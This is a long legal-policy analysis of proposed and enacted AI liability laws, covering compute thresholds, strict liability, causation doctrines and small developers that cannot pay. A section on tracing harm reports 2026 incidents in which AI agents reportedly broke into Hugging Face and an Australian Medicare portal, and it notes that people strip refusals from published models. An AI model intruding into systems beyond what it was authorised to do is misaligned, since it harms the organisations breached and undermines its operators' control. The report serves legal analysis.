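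Two model state bills drafted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, came out in July 2026. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, and the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would bring powerful models under products liability. Munis reports that Weil has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. Vermont's H.792 and the federal AI LEAD Act would adapt products liability to AI in general, and California's AB 316 has removed one defence.

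Other bills would protect developers. The federal RISE Act would shield them when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their product to serve a client, and Illinois SB 3444 would shield frontier developers after a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier AI, would limit what states can require.

| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Developers covered | Harm covered | Standard of liability | Effect on an uncovered developer |
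|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act (model bill) | Published July 2026 for states to adopt | Companies with a training run over 10²⁶ operations and a model capable of catastrophe | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, major infrastructure disruption or over $1 billion of property damage | Strict | None; negligence still applies |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act (model bill) | Published July 2026 for states to adopt | Companies with a training run over 10²⁶ operations, or with a sufficiently dangerous model | Harm from a defective model | Products liability | Covers it if its model is dangerous enough |
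| New York A8833 | In committee since January 2026 | Companies that first trained a model above a compute line and a $100 million cost line | Injuries to people not using the model | Strict, with defences | None |
| Rhode Island strict-liability bill | Introduced; not known to have passed | AI developers; press accounts give no size line | Injuries to people not using the model | Strict | Depends on any size line |
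| Vermont H.792 | Introduced 2026; not known to have passed | Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a covered system | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Reasonable care | Covers it |
| California AB 316 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Any harm | No new liability; bars one defence | Covers it |
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | In a Senate committee since September 2025 | Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system | Harm from a defective system | Products liability, part strict | Covers it |
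| RISE Act (federal) | Introduced June 2025; not law | Developers that publish specified documents | Clients' losses when a professional uses AI | Immunity short of recklessness | Could claim the shield |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Back in the Assignments Committee since May 2026 | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations or $100 million in compute cost | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, by certain routes | Liability only for intent or recklessness | No shield |
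| FRONTIER Act (federal) | In House committees; sponsor revising it | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations | Catastrophic risk | Regulation, with limits on state rules | No federal duties; negligence still applies |

### The ARCH Act clause by clause

The drafters put 10²⁶ in square brackets, which in a model bill marks a figure that each state can change. To be a "frontier AI developer", a company must have conducted or directed a training run above that figure, and it must develop, maintain or control a "frontier AI model". Such a model must be able to handle at least two kinds of intellectual task and to cause harm on the scale the act calls catastrophic. The company with $20 million does not meet the training-run condition, however dangerous its model is.

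The compute condition applies to the company, whichever of its models did the damage. A laboratory might train one model with 3×10²⁶ operations and later a smaller one with 5×10²⁵ that turns out to be very good at attacking power grids. The laboratory is strictly liable if the smaller model causes a catastrophe, but a rival that has trained only an identical small model is not. The summary for legislators, Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes the compute threshold as a property of the model, so a state that followed the summary instead of the text would exempt the laboratory from strict liability too.

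The harm a developer causes must also reach a minimum. Deaths and injuries count towards it whether they come from one event or build up over any 12 months across all of the developer's models. The state frontier laws count only single incidents. A developer whose chatbots caused 100 suicides in a year could therefore be strictly liable, if each family could prove causation. If the total were 90, the families would have to rely on negligence and products liability. The act therefore does not help the victims of a near miss, on whom Weil's punitive damages depend.

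Above the minimum, a frontier developer is liable regardless of fault and cannot argue that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. Victims can sue individually or as a class, and contract terms that require arbitration or limit liability do not bind them. The drafters don't say whether the firms that lost $190 billion of business in the power grid example could recover it. The definition of catastrophic harm includes significant disruption of critical infrastructure, which helps those firms, but a court might still apply the usual rule against claims for purely financial loss.

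Developers in the "chain of development" are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and the developers then settle their shares among themselves. The chain includes the developer of a base model, any developer that materially improved it, and any developer that released the weights, but only if they are frontier AI developers. A small firm that fine-tuned the model is not part of the chain, even if the fine-tuning supplied the dangerous ability.

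If a small firm distilled a leading company's private model, meaning it trained its own model on that model's outputs, the leading company could also be strictly liable for what the new model does, perhaps even if the distillation broke its terms of service. The leading company would argue in its defence that its contribution was too remote for any reasonable factfinder to call it a proximate cause.

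A frontier developer that publishes weights is strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any deployment of them, or from any model derived from them, within five years of release. This clause extends liability to other people's modified versions, but it is narrower than the general rule, which has no time limit or foreseeability test. The drafters leave open whether the general rule still applies after five years. If it does not, the developer's liability ends while the weights are still freely available, and by then they may run on much cheaper hardware.

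The act exempts everyone else, including cloud providers, universities, end users and firms that build applications on a frontier model, unless a frontier developer in the chain controls them. The exemption covers only liability under the act. Another clause preserves all existing claims, including negligence, product liability and fraud, against both covered and uncovered developers.

### Who pays when an uncovered firm's model causes a catastrophe

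In the power grid example, the attack causes $10 billion of deaths, injuries and property damage, leaving aside other losses. The company with $20 million might have fine-tuned a model that a large laboratory trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and published two years earlier. If so, under the ARCH Act the laboratory would owe the whole $10 billion if it could reasonably have foreseen that someone would adapt the model for hacking. The fine-tuner would owe nothing under the act. Victims could still sue it for negligence, but they would have little reason to spend money proving carelessness to collect $20 million.

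The laboratory could not pass its liability downstream by contract, because the act voids any clause that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a frontier developer's losses. It could seek a contribution from other frontier developers in the chain. It would probably have to rely on ordinary state law to recover anything from the fine-tuner, and it could again get at most $20 million.

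The act would therefore give the laboratory a strong reason to test how easily others can make its model dangerous, and perhaps to keep the weights private. It would give the fine-tuner no new reason to be careful and might even weaken the existing one, since victims could sue a richer defendant without proving fault.

If the company had instead trained the model from scratch with 5×10²⁵ operations, the chain of development would contain no frontier developer, and the act would give the victims nothing. They would have to prove negligence, and if they won they would share at most $20 million, plus any insurance. The result would be the same if the company had fine-tuned a base model whose developer never crossed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, even if the two companies' combined training exceeded it.

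New York's A8833 would help these victims even less. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) describes strict liability for AI conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it, but only if neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended or reasonably anticipated that conduct. The attacker intended the blackout, so the bill would not apply. Even in cases the bill covers, a developer could avoid liability by showing that the system met the standard of care for a person doing the same job. Only the company that did the original training counts as the developer, and the $100 million cost threshold excludes small ones. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, also combined a compute threshold with a $100 million cost threshold.

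### One word in the other model bill

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill defines a frontier developer using the same two parts as the ARCH Act, but a company has to meet only one of them instead of both. It is covered if it has done a training run above 10²⁶ operations, or if it develops, maintains or controls a frontier AI model. The ability test for a frontier model is also much lower than the ARCH Act's. A general-purpose model qualifies if, without meaningful human control, it could cause a death, a substantial injury, severe psychological harm or significant infrastructure disruption.

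Under that wording, the company with $20 million is a manufacturer whether it trained its hacking model from scratch or fine-tuned someone else's. A startup that runs an ordinary chatbot on a published model is arguably a manufacturer too, because it "maintains" a model that could contribute to a suicide. The Future of Life Institute does not seem to want such broad coverage. Its summary of the bill, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), lists 10²⁶ operations as a requirement and promises that startups and university researchers will not be liable. A legislator could resolve the discrepancy either way by changing one word.

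Under this bill, the developer of a base model is not liable if it proves that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count as a substantial alteration, and neither does any change that the developer should have known its release would enable. People routinely remove the refusals from published models, so a developer that publishes weights could seldom use this defence for that kind of change. It would have a stronger defence if the alteration gave the model an unexpected new ability.

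Distributors and deployers (firms that resell a model or put it to use) are jointly liable if their own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. People harmed by a fine-tuned model could therefore sue the fine-tuner and the base developer together, but they would still have to prove that the model was defective.

### Bills without a size test

Vermont's *H.792* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026) comes closest to defining coverage by danger alone. It covers generative AI systems and "high-impact" systems "regardless of the number of parameters". A system can be high-impact because of its use, for example in running critical infrastructure, or because it performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten public safety or economic security. The small-business exemption applies only to deployers with fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000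 users, so even a ten-person company gets no exemption as a developer.

H.792 has wide coverage, but it would add less to negligence law than that coverage suggests because its standard of liability is reasonable care. A plaintiff alleging a defective design must show that the developer knew or should have known of the danger and that a practical alternative design existed. The alternative can include a different way of releasing the product, so a victim could argue that the company should have offered its hacking model through a monitored service. One clause seems to contain a drafting error, because it requires the plaintiff to prove that the developer *did* account for foreseeable unintended uses. Developers that test, document and disclose in specified ways would receive a rebuttable presumption that their product is not defective, and small firms could qualify too.

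The AI LEAD Act would do something similar nationwide. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*. Developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* (2025). The bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

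A deployer can ask a court to drop it from the case if the developer is available and solvent, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains. A business that deploys a model from a company with $20 million might have to stay in the case if that company can't pay the damages, which gives the business some reason to ask how careful the developer is. This incentive does not help when a criminal deploys a model whose weights are freely available.

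California's AB 316 is the only measure in the table that is already law. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new grounds for liability, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The RISE Act has no size test either. Its liability shield covers professional services, such as a doctor's use of a diagnostic tool, and would rarely matter in a catastrophe.

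### What a shield for frontier developers would do to smaller ones

Illinois SB 3444, by contrast, would use its size test to shield large developers from liability. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines a developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million in compute cost. The shield applies if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, and if it published a transparency report and followed a published safety protocol before release. It covers only "critical harms", which must be caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime.

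Suppose three companies each carelessly release a model that carries out a cyberattack on its own and destroys $2 billion of property. The first is a frontier developer that has published the documents, the second is a rich company whose model falls below both thresholds, and the third is the company with $20 million.

| Company | What it owes under SB 3444 | What it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer with $20 billion | $0 | $0 |
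| Company below the lines with $20 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Company below the lines with $20 million | $2 billion | $20 million |

The smaller companies would still be liable even if they published and followed the same protocol. The rich company could gain the liability shield by training its next model a little longer. It would then also have to meet the duties in the frontier AI laws, but it might decide the shield is worth that.

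The shield would also let a frontier developer owe less for a larger accident. If the developer's carelessness led its model to destroy $900 million of property in the same way, it would owe the full amount, but if the damage reached $1.1 billion, it would owe nothing. If an uncovered firm had fine-tuned the model, the victims would lose their claim against the richer frontier developer and be left with the fine-tuner's $20 million. The ARCH Act would put that loss on the frontier developer instead.

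SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate extended its deadline three times, and on May 22, 2026, the bill went back to the Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Its sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, had said in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief for AI developers, according to PPC Land (2026). Governor JB Pritzker instead signed SB 315, which does not affect tort claims.

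### What federal pre-emption would leave to the states

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives developers no immunity, so they would remain open to negligence suits. Its immunity is for the licensed organisations that would assess the largest developers, and it protects them from claims over a catastrophe unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The bill limits state law on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, with an exception for generally applicable law. A state strict-liability statute like the ARCH Act would not fall under that exception because it applies only to AI companies, but it would probably survive because it does not deal with those areas.

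The bill could have made uncovered developers harder to regulate. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from placing new obligations on "AI developers" in those three areas of frontier risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A court might have read that to stop a state from requiring incident reports from companies below 10²⁶ operations, even though the federal duties would not have applied to them. In November, Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, proposed a federal minimum that more protective state laws could exceed. As of November 29, she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

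Like the AI LEAD and RISE Acts, the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress.

### Why drafters use thresholds, and whether liability needs them

The Future of Life Institute wants liability to fall on the few companies that train the most powerful models, such as OpenAI and Meta. It argues that these companies use contracts to shift responsibility to smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. That is a fair reason to exempt a startup that builds an application on a frontier model, but not a small company that trained its own model, since no one is better able to test that model.

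The threshold also helps the ARCH Act fit the existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities. The act's findings describe frontier development as concentrated in a few companies that profit from it, a description that would not fit if the act covered everyone who fine-tunes a model. A legislature can impose strict liability on a common activity, but it would then be harder to present the act as a settled rule applied to a new case.

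Compute also has a practical advantage, because a company can calculate it before training begins. Ability is harder to define in advance. Under H.792, a developer would have to guess what counts as a "high" level of performance at a task that poses a "serious" risk, and whether someone could "easily" modify its model to reach that level.

These reasons are stronger for regulation than for liability. A frontier AI law costs a covered company money every year, whether or not its model ever hurts anyone. If frameworks and audits cost $500,000 a year, the company with $20 million would spend 2.5% of its assets on them each year. Leaving aside insurance and lawyers, strict liability for catastrophes costs it nothing until one happens. If the chance of one is 1 in 10,000 a year, its expected loss is at most $2,000 a year. Sparing small firms paperwork is therefore a poor reason to exempt them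 from liability for mass deaths.

A court also doesn't need the compute figure to tell whether a model was dangerous. By the time anyone sues under the ARCH Act, the model has already caused 100 deaths or another listed harm, so its ability to do so is hardly in dispute. The compute test then only excuses developers whose models were just as dangerous but took less compute to train.

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given ability with less computation, so a fixed computation threshold excludes a larger number of dangerous models each year. The U.S. House bill would direct an official to consider such advances when reviewing the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, but would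 allow that official only to raise them.

A legislature could drop the compute condition from the ARCH Act and keep the minimum harm requirement. Any company whose model caused a catastrophe would be strictly liable, and no company would have to predict whether a regulator would call its model high-impact. The drafters would need to rewrite the words "maintains, or controls" to keep protecting startups that merely host someone else's model. Publishers of small open-weight models might also withdraw them, as Ball fears. The change would make little difference to the company with $20 million, which a negligence suit over the same disaster could already bankrupt. It would matter much more to a rich company that has never crossed 10²⁶ operations, because it could owe billions of dollars without anyone having to prove it was careless.

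## Proving fault and tracing harm to one developer's model

In the power grid example so far, the victims know which model the attacker used. In a real case they would have to prove it, even under a strict liability statute. In a negligence suit, the victims must show that the attacker used AI, that the AI was this company's model, that the damage would not have happened without it, and that the company was careless.

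If the victims had a 70% chance of persuading the jury on each of the four points, and the points were independent, they would have only a 24% chance of succeeding on all four. Every point is harder to prove when a company has published its model's weights.

| What the victims must prove | Evidence if the company runs the model on its own servers | Evidence if the company has published the weights |
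|---|---|---|
| The attacker used AI | The company's usage logs | Whatever is left on the attacker's computer |
| It was this company's model | Logs that match a user's session to the attack | Many modified copies, on machines nobody can list |
| The damage would not have happened without it | Logs of what the attacker asked for and received | Little, and the attacker had other free models to choose from |
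| The company was careless | Records of testing, monitoring and responses to warnings | Records of testing before release, if the company made any |

### Who has the records

Two incidents in 2026 involved agents that OpenAI was running itself, so it had logs of what they did. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13, according to its co-founder Thomas Wolf. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it, but it did not know whose. OpenAI's staff found clues in their own logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19, and the two companies first discussed the matter around July 20, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times that relies partly on unnamed sources. Establishing who was responsible therefore took about a week after the intrusion ended. OpenAI said the report contained "several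 inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

In Australia it took much longer. An OpenAI agent gained access to a Medicare statistics portal on June 19, Australian time, and OpenAI had the evidence in its own records all along. By August 12, its security team had recorded the incident internally, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the event, and the agency's staff noticed the email the next day. This timeline comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament.

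Outsiders can sometimes trace activity to a developer's AI themselves. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found traces on Hugging Face from as early as May 13 that he attributed to OpenAI's agents. Two outside experts agreed, because the activity resembled what those agents had done elsewhere. In another case, OpenAI's employees learned that its AI was responsible only after an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, had found the activity, according to two people quoted anonymously in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. This kind of matching requires known behaviour for comparison, which investigators would rarely have for a small company's model that one attacker had modified and run at home.

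If a stranger had carried out either intrusion with a downloaded model, the model's publisher would have had no logs to search. The victims would have needed the police to find the attacker's computer before the attacker wiped it. An expert could then compare the model on that computer with published models. An unmodified copy would match exactly, and a fine-tuned copy would probably be close enough to show which base model it came from. It would be harder to tell which of several companies had published the version the attacker started with.

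Harm from a model that a small company runs itself may not be easy to trace either. Storing logs costs money, and the American frontier AI laws don't require an uncovered developer to keep any.

### The defence that another model would have done

Even if the police find the company's model on the attacker's computer, the victims must still show that the blackout would not have happened "but for" the company's conduct. The company can reply that the attacker would have downloaded another free model.

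A jury would have to judge how much difference the company's model made. Suppose experts estimate that the attacker had a 50% chance of success with this model and a 20% chance with the best alternative. Of every 50 successful attacks with the model, about 20 would have succeeded anyway and 30 would not:

**chance that the model made the difference = (chance of success with it − chance without it) ÷ chance of success with it**

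Here the answer is 60%, so the victims have shown that the model was more likely than not a cause. If the best alternative gave the attacker a 30% chance, the answer would be 40%, and they would lose. So the model must have more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. Some courts reason the same way about chemicals suspected of causing disease.

The defence gets stronger as more companies publish similar models. If ten companies publish equally good hacking models, each can point to the other nine, and the but-for test would excuse them all. Judges have made an exception to that test in a similar situation. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. The railway was liable even if the other fire would have destroyed the property on its own. But both fires had actually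 burned there, while the other nine models played no part in the blackout. The victims would have to persuade a judge that someone who supplies the means for an attack can't escape liability by naming other possible suppliers, and it is unclear how many judges would agree.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can raise the same defence, but its logs may contain evidence against that defence. For example, they might show that the attacker had complained that other tools failed before this model solved the problem.

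### Linking the carelessness to the damage

In a negligence suit, victims must also show that the company's carelessness caused the harm. If the company never tested how well its model could attack power equipment, for example, the victims would have to show that testing would have prevented the harm, perhaps by persuading the company to keep the weights private. Weil argues that this causal link may be difficult to prove because AI models are so opaque, and he considers that difficulty a reason for strict liability.

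Causation is even harder to prove when the company has published the model's weights. If the victims argue that the company should have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the company can answer that the attacker would have removed the refusals anyway. The victims would have a stronger argument that publishing the weights was itself careless, because the attacker could not have downloaded them if the company had kept them private.

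Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts often relax the rules on causation when carelessness is clear. In cases about missing warnings, many judges presume that the victim would have followed a proper warning. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard. The sailor had last been seen more than five hours before the crew noticed he was missing. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the appeals court still held the shipowner liable for full damages.

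*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) concerned a woman who developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it. The victims of the blackout could use the same reasoning. Publishing an untested hacking model is careless because it makes cyberattacks more likely, and a cyberattack followed.

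*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) may be the most useful precedent against a publisher of model weights. A father and his young son drowned in a hotel pool while nobody was watching. State law required the hotel to provide a lifeguard or post a sign saying there was none, and it had done neither. The California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that this failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. Victims could argue that a company that publishes weights, when it could have run a service with usage logs, has likewise deprived them of evidence. But the hotel had violated a safety statute, and a developer not covered by frontier AI laws doesn't violate one by publishing weights.

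In all of these cases the plaintiffs knew whom to sue, because the hospital had given the instructions and the hotel owned the pool. Lenient rules like these help victims only if they know whose model the attacker used.

Judges usually relax these rules when they have seen strong evidence of carelessness, so Ramakrishnan suspects that victims might lose this help under strict liability. Judges might then examine causation more strictly and dismiss more cases, though he calls this speculative.

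### How the need for proof can reward the riskier release

Ramakrishnan argues that publishing weights can be the safer choice in court, and that negligence law partly corrects this. Numbers make the argument easier to judge. Suppose an attack would cause $10 million of damage, which the company with $20 million could pay, and the company expects the following figures.

| | Runs the model as a service | Publishes the weights |
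|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack each year | 1% | 3% |
| Expected harm each year | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Chance that victims can trace the model | 80% | 10% |
| Expected payment under strict liability | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| Chance that a jury finds the release careless | 10% | 90% |
| Expected payment under negligence | $8,000 | $27,000 |

Under strict liability, the company would save $50,000 a year by choosing the release that does three times as much harm. Under negligence, it would do better to run the service, because a jury would probably find the publication negligent but not the monitored service.

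Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence softens the problem therefore holds for these figures, but it depends on how reliably juries clear companies that took care. If a jury had an even chance of finding the monitored service careless too, the company would expect to pay $40,000 a year for running the service and only $27,000 for publishing. With the other figures unchanged, publishing carries the lower expected liability once that chance passes about one in three. Even when negligence law favors the monitored service, a company that publishes expects to pay less than a tenth of the harm it causes. Better tracing would raise that share more than a different standard of liability would. If victims could trace half of the attacks that used published weights, the expected liability for publishing under strict liability would rise from $30,000 to $150,000.

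### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan thinks some scholars worry too much that nobody can prove carelessness when even experts cannot explain why a model behaved as it did. Courts judge car makers by their policies, their release decisions and the accident rates of their cars, and they decide whether an employer supervised its staff properly without explaining how an employee's brain works. A small AI company may have no written policies or record of why it released a model, so courts may have less to examine, though a jury might treat that absence as a sign of carelessness.

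For clear malfunctions, Ramakrishnan would go further and let victims reach a jury without any other evidence of fault. Negligence law already allows this under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). The standard example is a barrel that falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, since barrels rarely fall unless somebody has been careless. He suggests that an AI model could be said to malfunction when it acts like a person and does something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or when it violates users' or bystanders' clear expectations of safety. A judge could then let the jury infer carelessness or, in a stronger version, require the developer to prove that it was careful.

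An older form of the doctrine applies only to things under the defendant's exclusive control, which would exclude published weights. Ramakrishnan prefers a newer form, in which the court asks whether such accidents ordinarily result from carelessness by people in the defendant's position.

The rule would probably not help the victims much in the power grid case, because the model did what the attacker wanted. They could argue that the model malfunctioned by obeying, since a person who carried out the attack on request would be committing a crime. But Ramakrishnan's examples are chatbots that encourage suicide or confirm a psychotic user's delusions, and he treats criminal misuse separately. The rule would fit better if an electricity company had downloaded the model to look for weaknesses in a test network and the model had attacked the real grid without being told to. The developer could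 still try to show that someone else's changes to the model had caused the malfunction.

One objection is that victims who don't have to prove carelessness have less reason to investigate it, so the public learns less about what the company did. Ramakrishnan accepts that this has some force, but replies that it is unfair to make a victim with a strong claim bear extra costs for everyone else's benefit, and that victims would still look for evidence of fault because such evidence increases their damages.

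### When any of several models could have done it

Courts have also dealt with victims who know that one of a few people harmed them but can't prove which one. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man at the same moment, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury, and since neither could, both were liable for all of it.

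Suppose the police find two hacking models on the attacker's computer, one from the company with $20 million and one from a rich company whose model falls just below the compute threshold. Nobody can tell which one the attacker used. If both companies were careless in publishing their models, the victims could rely on *Summers* to recover all $10 billion for deaths, injuries and property damage from the rich company, even though there is an even chance that the attacker didn't use its model. If the rich company had been careful, the rule would not apply. The victims could then sue only the small company, and an even chance that the attacker used its model is not quite enough to win. Courts would also hesitate to extend a rule about two hunters to forty models.

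In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell had developed tumours that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later she could not tell which one had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

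If the company's model accounted for 2% of downloads of models that could have carried out the attack, the company would owe 2% of the $10 billion in damage, or $200 million, which is ten times what it owns. For an attack that caused $50 million in damage, it would owe $1 million, which it could pay.

However, DES pills were made to the same formula, whereas AI models differ greatly. A general model with millions of downloads may be of little use to a hacker, while a specialised hacking model with only a few thousand may be far more dangerous. Download figures would therefore be a poor measure of the risk each company created. In *Hamilton v. Beretta*, New York's highest court rejected market-share liability for handguns, partly because guns, unlike DES pills, are not identical. *Sindell* would fit best where several firms had published nearly identical versions of one base model.

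A court could also make the company pay in proportion to the probability that its model caused the harm. Many American courts do something similar when a doctor's carelessness reduces a patient's chance of survival, but they have mostly not extended the idea beyond medicine. If an accident does $10 million in harm and there is a 40% chance that the company's model caused it, the victims receive nothing under the usual rule and $4 million under the proportional one. If the chance is 60%, they receive $10 million under the usual rule and $6 million under the proportional one. Over many accidents, proportional payments would match the harm the company caused, while the usual rule would never make a company pay if its probability was always 40%.

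Under a proportional rule, a 1 in 500 chance that a small company's model was responsible for a $10 billion catastrophe would make the company liable for $20 million, which would bankrupt it. This would make the threat of a suit much harder to ignore, but it would also ruin many publishers whose models had nothing to do with the attack.

Victims can also lose under proportional rules. In *Barker v. Corus* (2006), a case about the cancer mesothelioma, Britain's House of Lords held that employers who had carelessly exposed a worker to asbestos each owed only a share of the damages, based on their contribution to the risk. If some employers were bankrupt, the worker's family could not recover those employers' shares. Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma within three months. In a group of small AI developers, many would be unable to pay their shares.

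### Disclosure and presumptions in Europe

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence when ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the claimant establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

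Another presumption applies in technically complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. According to the directive's preamble, someone suing over an AI system can benefit from this presumption without explaining the system's particular characteristics. The manufacturer can rebut any of the presumptions with evidence.

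In the power grid example, the patient whose ventilator lost power could use these rules in Europe if the company did not qualify for the exemption for non-commercial open-source software. But without the attacker's computer, the patient might lack the evidence to make a claim against this particular company plausible. The court could order the company to hand over its test results and download figures, but not usage logs that never existed. Disclosure covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so a company that ran no tests has no results to withhold, which further discourages testing. The presumption about broken safety rules would also help the patient less, because fewer mandatory rules apply to an uncovered developer's model.

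Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees reforms like these as growing recognition that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in court. But the reforms apply within national or European borders, while AI supply chains cross them. Tran's example is a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company's liability is relatively clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

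### Who would make a small developer keep records

Better records would help with several of these problems. *Catastrophic Liability* proposes that frontier developers document their safety work in detail, and cites aviation software, whose developers must keep records that let auditors trace each stage of development. It recommends that the next version of a voluntary federal framework for managing AI risk call for developers to record how they trade off risk against other goals, and why. A federal body could certify developers that comply. The paper argues that this would reduce the legal exposure of responsible companies. Ramakrishnan's view is less optimistic, because such records also help plaintiffs.

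Documents about risk decisions would help a jury decide whether a developer was careless, but they would not help victims identify the developer. To make that possible, a publisher of weights would need to keep an exact copy of every version it releases, a record of the base model it started from, and a list of who downloaded each version. None of this is expensive. These records would be most useful for published models, but few laws would require a small publisher to keep them.

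The American frontier AI laws impose no such duty below their thresholds. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation from developers of general-purpose models well below the systemic-risk threshold, but it exempts open-source models with public weights unless they pose systemic risk.

Judges could use negligence law to impose a duty to keep a list of downloads. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 case in which a court held that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, although most tugboats did not, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A jury could likewise find that a publisher should have kept a list. But it could do so only after the harm, in a suit against a publisher the victims had already identified, and without the list they may be unable to identify it.

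Private companies could act sooner. A site that hosts models could refuse weights without a record of their origin, and a developer could make the same record a condition of its base model's licence. A publisher could avoid the first requirement by putting the weights on its own website, and the second by starting from a base model with a looser licence.

A legislature could require basic records from anyone who publishes a model with advanced hacking ability, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. This would cost far less than a safety framework. The records would give investigators a shorter list of possible sources, although an attacker who got the file from a friend would not be on anyone's download list.

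## Why a developer that cannot pay takes too little care

With good download records, the victims of the blackout might prove their whole case against the company with $20 million, but they would still collect no more than it owns, plus any insurance. The company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few reachable assets to pay the damages a court would award. It therefore has less reason to prevent the blackout, because it knows beforehand that it can lose at most $20 million.

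### Shavell's model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out the standard economic account of how being unable to pay for harm affects a company's behaviour. He considers a company that can make an accident less likely by taking care, at some cost to itself. If the accident would do $100,000 of harm and the company has $30,000, it will treat the liability as if it were $30,000.

Call the harm L and the company's assets A, and suppose that A is smaller than L. A precaution is worth its cost to the public if:

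**cost < fall in risk × L**

Under strict liability, the company pays whenever it causes an accident, but never more than A. It gains from the precaution only if:

**cost < fall in risk × A**

If an accident would cause a loss L of $200 billion, a dollar of care is worth spending for society when it cuts the chance of the accident by more than 1 in 200 billion. A company with $20 million in assets gains from spending that dollar only if it cuts the chance by more than 1 in 20 million, a reduction 10,000 times as large.

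Under negligence, a company that takes the care the law requires owes nothing, so complying removes its whole expected loss. It will buy a required precaution if:

**cost < risk without the precaution × A**

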